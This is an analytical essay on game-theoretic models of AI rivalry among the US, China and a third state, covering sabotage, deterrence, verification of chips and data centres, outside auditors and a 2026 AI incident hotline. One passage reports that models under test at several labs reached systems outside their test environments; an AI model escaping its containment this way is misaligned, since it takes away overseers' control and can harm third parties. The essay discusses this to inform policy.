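At a shared cost of 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma in which each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, and they end with 50 each instead of 60. At a shared cost of 30, each does best by matching what it expects the other to do, and should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 53 per cent likely to hold back. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. In this model, that is true only if the shared cost is high enough and each country trusts the other.

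Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks, and leave incomplete information for later work, though it could matter a great deal. Suppose both countries privately put the shared cost at 30, but each thinks there is an even chance that the other puts it at 10. A country that puts it at 10 always accelerates, so neither can be more than 50 per cent confident that the other will hold back, and both accelerate even though they agree about the danger.

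In a longer version of the game, AGI may arrive in any round, and until then both countries profit from ordinary AI. With a shared cost of 10 and a careful pace that earns 2 more per round than accelerating, restraint is stable as long as the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below 25 per cent. Each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates once, but only if it can detect the other's acceleration.

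In these games a country can only speed up or hold back. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds the option of sabotage. The players are the United States and China, and their economies grow fastest if both cooperate. But if they play only once, each does better by sabotaging its rival whatever the rival does, so mutual sabotage is the equilibrium.

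An example with invented numbers shows how sabotage can be each country's best choice yet leave both worse off. Two equally fast countries each have a one-half chance of winning a prize worth 1. Either can give up 0.1 to halve the other's speed. If only one does so, its chance of winning rises to two thirds, which gives it an expected value of 0.57 after subtracting the 0.1. The other country is left with 0.33, which it could raise to 0.4 by retaliating. Each country therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both end up with 0.4, although each would have 0.5 if neither attacked.

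Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that follow from an AGI breakthrough, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. Abraham and colleagues are more hopeful about repeated play, perhaps because the countries in their model cannot damage each other between rounds. The papers agree that large shared risks give rivals a reason to cooperate.

### Riding out an attack

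In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND analysts Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States should prepare to survive a rival's breakthrough instead of threatening to prevent it. They recommend making the American AI industry harder to disable and developing defences against new AI-enabled weapons. They drew on the developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. The strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down.

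Mazarr's similar plan, "Resilient Equilibrium", adds formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes. He argues that MAIM gets the Cold War backwards, because nuclear peace depended on each side knowing it would gain nothing by striking first, while under MAIM each side would always be preparing to strike first.

Suppose A has one data centre that B can disable 60 per cent of the time. If A's success would leave B 60 units worse off, an attack is worth 36 units to B, more than the 20 it would lose by attacking. If A has three separate data centres, any of which could finish the work, B's chance of disabling all of them is about 22 per cent. An attack is then worth only about 13 units, so B has no reason to try.

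MAIM requires almost the opposite. Delaney suggests that its supporters should leave data centres somewhat open to foreign spies, so that rivals can monitor the work and disrupt it without missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a state that hardens its projects may look as if it is preparing a bid for dominance. That warning is a problem for Mazarr's proposal, which includes concealment among its protective measures. Backup data centres in known locations would make an attack less worthwhile and would raise B's suspicion less than concealment would.

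The value of rideout also depends on what B fears. It suits a world in which AI improves gradually, as Mazarr expects, and B has time to develop defences. If B fears that A will lose control of a superintelligence, keeping its own data centres intact would do little to reassure it.

### What a third rival changes

The debate only briefly addresses a third state. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because it cannot compete in AI itself. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country in Russia's position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. MIRI mentions that the threats could come from a third party, but does not analyze that case. Any other effects of a third rival must be inferred from two-player arguments, and the examples below use invented numbers.

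In the sabotage contest above, a third rival can remove the reason to attack. Three equally fast countries each have a one in three chance of winning. Suppose each act of sabotage reduces A's payoff by 0.1. Slowing B raises A's chance only to 0.4, because C benefits just as much without reducing its own payoff. That leaves A with 0.3, less than it started with, and slowing both rivals also leaves it with 0.3. Attacking both improves A's payoff only if each act reduces it by less than about 0.08, compared with about 0.17 for attacking the single rival in the two-country contest. Mutual sabotage is therefore less certain among three rivals than in Root's game, at least if A minds losing to B no more than losing to C.

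If the two leaders sabotage each other, the third gains. Suppose A and B are each twice as fast as C, so that A, B and C have 40, 40 and 20 per cent chances of winning. If A and B halve each other's speed, all three have a one-in-three chance. C therefore has a motive to provoke the sabotage. Similarly, in a three-way duel, the weakest shooter does best when the other two fire at each other.

C might do so by attacking A and leaving evidence that points to B. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods, and Delaney mentions hiring local criminals to cut a data centre's cables. As C gets better at forgery, A can conclude less from evidence against B, even when B is guilty. Suppose A thinks B is twice as likely as C to have sabotaged it, and then finds code in B's style. If B would leave such traces 30 per cent of the time and C could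 fake them only 5 per cent of the time, A should be 92 per cent sure that B did it. If C can fake them well and would do so 70 per cent of the time, A's confidence in B's guilt should fall from 67 to 46 per cent.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, since the risk of sabotage deters a state whether or not it can identify the saboteur. In a two-way contest, the victim of sabotage knows whom to suspect and negotiate with. In a three-way contest, state A might reach an agreement with B while C continued the attacks, or retaliate against the wrong country. A backup data centre would help A against either rival, even if A did not know which one was responsible.

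A state may also have to deter two rival projects at once. In the earlier example, A gains 50 from success and loses 20 if its attempt is sabotaged, so B deters A if it can stop A 80 per cent of the time. Now suppose C is racing too, and B has to divide its agents and cyber weapons, which leaves it a 50 per cent chance of stopping each. If both A and C escape sabotage, only one can win. An attempt is worth 15 to A if A would win in that case, and about 9 if each is equally likely to win. A therefore races, and so does C. B might do better to threaten only A, the leader, but then C could take the lead.

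Two countries that fear the same project may each leave the sabotage to the other. Suppose A's success would reduce B's payoff by 60, while sabotage is certain to work and would reduce it by 20. If B is A's only rival, it acts. If C is in the same position as B, there is an equilibrium in which each holds back one third of the time, hoping that the other will act, and one time in nine neither does. B and C could avoid this by agreeing on who should act, but they would first have to tell each other what they knew about A.

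### A three-player model of Taiwan

*How does uncertainty over a critical asset* (Feng, 2025), an undergraduate honours thesis at Emory University, presents one of the few formal models with three players. The model concerns bargaining over an asset rather than sabotage. China makes Taiwan an offer over Taiwan's chip industry, which could affect who leads in AI. If Taiwan refuses, war follows, and the United States decides whether to join. The United States gains if China gets less than it wants.

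In the first version, nobody knows how much the chip industry will matter to future power, and only the United States knows how bad it would consider a war. It can announce this or tell Taiwan in private. Feng finds that public statements are unreliable because Washington would use them to influence China's offer. Private messages to Taiwan can be truthful, as long as China does not overhear them.

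Let *p* be Taiwan's chance of winning alone and *p′* its chance with American help. Let *r* and *r′* be the shares of the asset's future value that survive each kind of war, and *V* that future value. The United States joins if its cost of war is at most

(*p′* − *p*) × *g* + (*r′p′* − *rp*) × *V*

where *g* measures how much closer American aims are to Taiwan's than to China's. Suppose *p* is 0.3, *p′* is 0.6 and *g* is 0.6. If 80 per cent of the value survives a war between China and Taiwan, and 60 per cent survives a war that includes the United States, the highest acceptable cost is 0.30 when *V* is 1 and 0.54 when it is 3. A more valuable industry makes intervention more likely. But if only 30 per cent survives the larger war, the figure falls from 0.12 to 0, and a more valuable industry makes intervention less likely. The United States would be fighting over factories that its own intervention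 helped to destroy.

Feng finds that a three-way war becomes more likely as the asset's expected value rises, up to a point. If the value is extremely high, China avoids actions that risk war because it has too much to lose.

In the second version, only Taiwan knows how valuable the industry will be. It refuses low offers even when the industry is worth little, because it wants the United States to believe the industry is worth defending. The United States knows this, so it relies on its prior belief. War becomes more likely, especially if everyone initially thought the industry was important.

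The thesis shows how private information held by one of three players can draw another into a war. But in its model, Taiwan is not racing for AGI and the United States is Taiwan's friend from the start, so the thesis does not show what three rivals would do if any two might combine against the third. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Delaney adds that attacks on American data centres would seem less extreme if fighting over Taiwan had already begun.

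### What players do in simulations

Games with human players can include more than two sides, although the players risk nothing by starting a war. Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the development of very powerful AI. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), it usually has four teams, which represent technology companies and governments such as those of the United States and China. Teams can make secret moves, so they do not know everything their rivals are doing.

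*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games over four years. In the games, companies usually ended up racing, and they often gave safety less priority than they told governments. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful AI. These findings come from the facilitators' experience of the games rather than a controlled experiment, so they cannot show how much secrecy or the number of teams contributed to these outcomes.

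MIRI's essay reports that American and Chinese players in tabletop games about AI often secretly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. MIRI admits that its sample is small, but the pattern fits its view that sabotage delays a project without preventing it.

*Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (RAND, 2026) describes Breakwater, a game about a contest between the United States and China. The game tests when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, and how their beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks they take. RAND offers only initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, so the game cannot yet show how often such attacks would happen. It also leaves out any third state that might gain from an attack.

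Another set of RAND exercises suggests that beliefs about AGI do affect policy recommendations. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive American response. They also wanted to bypass the government's usual procedures, which would leave less time to check the intelligence.

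Between June 2025 and April 2026, RAND also ran seven two-hour games in which a Chinese campaign to exploit American anger over AI ended in physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* reports that the players, acting as American policymakers, struggled to work out who was responsible in time to respond, because protest, foreign influence and sabotage were hard to tell apart. The scenario had only one foreign culprit, and no other state tried to frame China.

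## Reassuring one rival without alarming another

If state A fears sabotage or attack, it can try to show its rivals, B and C, that it is no danger to them. But the evidence that would convince B may also reveal A's weaknesses, and B may pass that evidence on to C. If A and B exchange evidence in private, C may suspect collusion, as both Moscow and Beijing did in 1969.

### What else an inspector sees

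Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, start from a puzzle like Fearon's about war. Rivals could save money by negotiating the same outcome they would reach by arming, yet they rarely do. They think the main obstacle is monitoring, which has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying but not so much that it endangers the state. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* explains that information collected to check an agreement can also expose other capabilities or targets.

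In the earlier model of secret arming, B needed an 80 per cent chance of detecting a programme to deter A. Suppose inspections could provide that, but every 10 percentage points of detection also revealed enough about A's bases to raise the value of a surprise attack to B by 3. If an attack costs B 20, B gains by attacking once detection passes 67 per cent. A won't accept inspections above that level and B can't trust A below 80 per cent, so there is no agreement. If the inspectors saw less of the bases, so that each 10 points added only 2, B would never gain by attacking, and any level of detection from 80 per cent upwards would work.

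Now suppose the inspectors' reports reach C, which could attack A at a cost of only 15. C gains by attacking once detection passes 75 per cent, so the agreement that was safe between A and B is no longer safe. A has to judge an inspection by the most dangerous state that might read the results. (C is an addition to Coe and Vaynman's theory, which has two players. In their main model only one side can arm, but Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results hold when both can.)

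### Three equal arsenals

Two nuclear powers can agree on equal numbers. If three powers each have 100 warheads, any one of them faces a combined 200. Giving A 200 would let it match the other two together, but B would then face 300 with only 100 of its own. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the three arsenals, each power can match the other two only if

*a* ≥ *b* + *c*,  *b* ≥ *a* + *c*  and  *c* ≥ *a* + *b*

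Adding these up shows that the total must be at least twice itself, which is possible only if all three arsenals are zero.

*Strategic stability in a new era* (2025) draws on the analyst Andrew Krepinevich, who thinks no two powers would let a third get far enough ahead to match them both. He also expects each power to want enough weapons to survive a first strike by the other two, which makes larger arsenals more attractive.

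A power can retaliate without matching its rivals' arsenals if enough of its weapons survive an attack. Suppose each attacking warhead has an even chance of destroying one of A's 100 weapons. If all of them are on land, about 50 survive an attack by B and 25 survive an attack by B and C together. If A keeps half of them on submarines that nobody can find, about 53 survive even the joint attack. B and C would also have used up their own warheads and would have to trust each other afterwards. Hidden submarines may therefore reassure A more than an equal limit on all three arsenals would, but A could not show inspectors where they were.

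The real arsenals are far from equal. For 2024, *Strategic stability in a new era* gives the United States 3,708 warheads, Russia 4,380 and China about 500, though China's number is growing quickly. China has built some 320 missile silos in its northern deserts, and outsiders don't know whether all of them will hold missiles. Empty silos would protect the missiles by making an attacker guess which silos hold them, but would also make a limit on missiles harder to verify.

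### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

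Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same and did nothing to upset the balance, such as building up its missile defences. Fakti.bg's *Reuters* (2026) adds that Moscow wants any new agreement to take account of the British and French arsenals. President Trump called the offer a good idea but did not take it up. Hürriyet Daily News' *US urges three-way Russia, China nuclear deal, after treaty ends* reports that after the treaty expired he called it "badly negotiated" and asked for a new one. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said an agreement that ignored China's build-up, which he accused Russia of supporting, would make the United States less safe.

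China's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, Shen Jian, replied that it was not "fair, reasonable or realistic" to expect China to join three-way talks, because its arsenal was so much smaller (TRT World's *US holds high-level nuclear talks with Russia and China in Geneva*). Both governments have reasonable concerns. If all three countries were limited to 1,550 warheads, China could more than double its present arsenal of just over 600, and the United States would face a combined 3,100 Russian and Chinese warheads. But limiting each country to its present level would make China's inferiority permanent.

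In late February, American officials met the Russians in Geneva one day and the Chinese the next. Separate meetings allow franker discussion, but each delegation must guess what the Americans told the other. An American official suggested bringing in Britain and France. In September, after a visit by the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, Trump called for three-way negotiations (The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump calls for trilateral U.S.-Russia-China negotiations after Xi visit* (2026)).

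On 19 November Trump, Xi and President Putin held an unprecedented three-way meeting in Shenzhen. They announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but no arms limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump said that when China was asked to stop building weapons, it asked whether he would give up 2,000. On the 2024 figures, that would leave the United States with about 1,700, still more than three times as many as China. Xi's statement left out China's usual condition that the two larger powers make deep cuts first. This could signal flexibility, but the omission doesn't commit China to anything, and China can restore the condition later.

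Rivals could avoid arguing over equal ceilings. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball proposes that all five recognised nuclear powers freeze their forces and add no warheads to existing long-range missiles and bombers. A freeze doesn't require agreement on a fair balance, but China might still reject it because it is behind. Inspectors would also have to know which silos were full. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* discusses an approach covering both conventional and nuclear missiles with ranges above 500 kilometres. A country could then accept fewer of one kind in return for more of the other, but inspectors would have to visit more of its ordinary military bases.

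*Strategic stability in a new era* recommends more modest aims than limits on numbers, such as measures to prevent accidents, which require little inspection. American and Chinese officers met in Shanghai in November to discuss unsafe encounters between their forces, but a memorandum on preventing accidents has made slow progress (The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026)).

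### Restraint that a rival can believe

With AI, rivals may fear a weapon that does not yet exist. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, even if it could do so easily. Patell and Guest call such a use "trampling".

Any government can claim to be restrained, so the first option to consider is a costly signal. Suppose a restrained American government would gain 60 by avoiding a preventive war, while an aggressive one would gain 500 if its rivals trusted it long enough for it to dominate them. Spending 50 on a gesture of goodwill would prove nothing, because both types of government would gain more than they spent. A public promise with a penalty for breaking it seems better, since a restrained government would keep its promise and never incur the penalty. But the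 penalty would have to be more than 500 to deter an aggressive government from making the promise and breaking it later. Once that government dominated its rivals, they might also be unable to impose the penalty.

Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a "type shift" problem, in which a government's aims change. A president may sincerely promise restraint and then be tempted by the power AI brings, or lose office to someone less restrained. But political uncertainty can sometimes help states reach agreements. In a later book, Vaynman argues that when a rival's politics change, states that had relied on informal understandings may make lightly monitored agreements, and states that had expected deception may risk an agreement with intensive verification.

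Restraint is easier to demonstrate if the rival has doubts about the threat. Suppose B sees a 60 per cent chance that AI can give one country a decisive advantage, a 50 per cent chance that the United States will get it if so, and a 40 per cent chance that the United States would then trample B. The overall risk is 12 per cent. If being trampled would do B 200 units of harm and launching a preventive attack would do it 20, B attacks when the risk is above 10 per cent. Lowering the third figure from 40 to 30 per cent reduces the overall risk to 9 per cent, which is enough to prevent the attack. If B were certain that AI could give a decisive advantage and that the United States would get it, the third figure would have to fall below 10 per cent.

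The United States could also make it difficult or impossible for itself to trample on other countries, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. Their other ideas include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications for how AI models should behave. If the specifications were public, China and Russia could both read them, but neither could be sure that the American armed forces did not have another model with different instructions.

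A company can show restraint by holding back a new model, but outsiders can't tell from this whether it has also stopped training. A slowdown is therefore convincing only if they can check what the company does before release.

Some Americans may see this as a concession to adversaries. Patell and Guest answer that it is meant to spare the United States a costly war, and that the country sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory during the Cold War.

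### Inspecting chips and data centres

Inspectors at a data centre could count the chips and measure how much power they use. This would show how large a model A could train there, but not whether it was training one or serving customers. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe the general dilemma that states may want to restrict a technology's military uses but not its valuable civilian ones. Inspectors who looked closely enough at the software to tell whether A was training a model or serving customers might also learn its training methods and see its customers' data.

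Suppose A has declared 100 data centres and is secretly carrying out a forbidden training run. Inspectors choose sites at random and will recognise the run if they visit a site involved in it. If A has spread the run over ten sites, 15 visits give them about an 82 per cent chance of finding it. If A has kept it at one site, they need 80 visits for an 80 per cent chance. Those 80 visits would show them most of A's data centres and give a rival that believes in MAIM a list of targets. Visits to declared sites will not find a run at an undeclared site or on chips rented abroad.

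A device that reported only whether a training run had exceeded an agreed size would reveal much less. But B would have to trust equipment in A's building, and A would have to trust that B had not hidden a means of spying in it. If A and B designed the device together, C would have to trust both of them.

### Auditors and the calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. He promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to Anthropic's systems to check its safety measures, report incidents and assess models during training (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026)). Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same, and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with Amodei. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction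 but said the details needed work. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories took nine hours to endorse a slower pace.

Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, with outside evaluators confirming that they had, but he did not propose to stop training. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* notes that competition law might not allow the companies to coordinate their pace. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Hassabis wants an industry body to test models before release and perhaps coordinate a slowdown, and that Musk has suggested that competitors review each other's models. A competitor might be good at finding faults, but it would also see its rival's work early.

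These calls for a slowdown may have been costly signals, because Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public and a slowdown could put off investors. But National Review, cited in The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*, suspects the leading companies would benefit from rules that protected their position. Amodei's promise of access is better evidence of restraint than the calls, because evaluators inside the company could report if the company broke its word.

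Trump called the warnings of catastrophe "a hoax" and cited competition with China. Vice President JD Vance said that companies building Frankenstein should stop. On 29 September, however, Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a voluntary accord. It calls for internal controls on advanced models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. Trump described it as morally binding, but it created no new legal requirements (Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). None of these measures limits how fast a company may develop its models.

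At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire the outside auditors by the end of the year. They aim to have their board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027, the Singapore broadcaster CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Under the accord, the auditors report to the company's board, so their audits may reassure Americans without giving Beijing much information. Even a published report would not convince everyone equally. Suppose B and C each put the chance of a secret training run at 40 per cent, and an honest auditor would find such a run four times in five. The auditor reports that there is none. If B trusts the auditor, its estimate falls to 12 per cent. If C thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the auditor would say this whatever it found, its estimate falls only to 36 per cent. If each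 rival attacks when its estimate is above one third, C still attacks after the report but B does not.

Beijing may also see less of a distinction between companies and government than Americans do. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. In September, those researchers would have seen American companies calling for a slower pace while the American president rejected it.

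### A hotline for AI incidents

During Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the proposal was for notifications of incidents that threatened national security. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have already disclosed cases in which models under test reached systems outside their test environments.

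Suppose AI agents from A break into B's computers, and B thinks an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. A calls to say it was an accident. If A would make this call 80 per cent of the time after an accident and 40 per cent of the time after an attack, B should now be 67 per cent sure that it was an accident. The call is much more convincing if it comes before B has noticed anything, because an attacker would rarely give itself away. If A would call that early only 5 per cent of the time after an attack, but still 80 per cent of the time after an accident, B can be 94 per cent sure.

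An early warning also tells B that A has lost control of a model, and perhaps how to exploit the same weakness. A may wait to see whether B notices, which makes its warning less believable when it comes. Clear rules on when to warn would help, because B could then treat a late warning as a bad sign. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after a warning. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the U.S. and Chinese governments need to start talking regularly before a crisis.

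### Where the American and Chinese talks stand

In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said one aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former officials argue that such talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read this argument too, which gives them a reason to say less. A delegation can also exaggerate its progress or its fears, and the other side has little means of checking its claims during the talks.

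In September the two governments scheduled the next exchange for November. Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that, while it was ahead, he did not want to open up its technology to China. He put the American lead at a year or more (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), longer than most of the estimates described earlier. Such a boast may please American voters, but it makes the United States look more threatening if Beijing believes it.

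On 10 November Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Six days later the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement was not in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control.

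Neither government has explained how it would monitor the military understanding (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Compliance would be hard to check, because an officer who approves every recommendation from a machine looks much the same from outside as one who considers each. Trump also said in Shenzhen that both leaders wanted AI regulation (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*), two months after dismissing the need for it at home. Beijing has to decide which statement to believe. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in December.

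Russia takes part in the new nuclear dialogue but not in the AI dialogue or the incident channel. Published accounts of the three presidents' joint statement mention nuclear risks, UN reform, energy and international courts, but not AI. The AI companies are not part of the channel either, although they will often be the first to know about an incident and will have to tell their governments before anyone can use the channel.

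Moscow knows that Washington and Beijing are discussing AI but has to guess what they say about Russia. The two governments could reduce Moscow's suspicion by sending Moscow alerts about dangers to all three countries, but each alert would reveal a weakness in an American or Chinese system.
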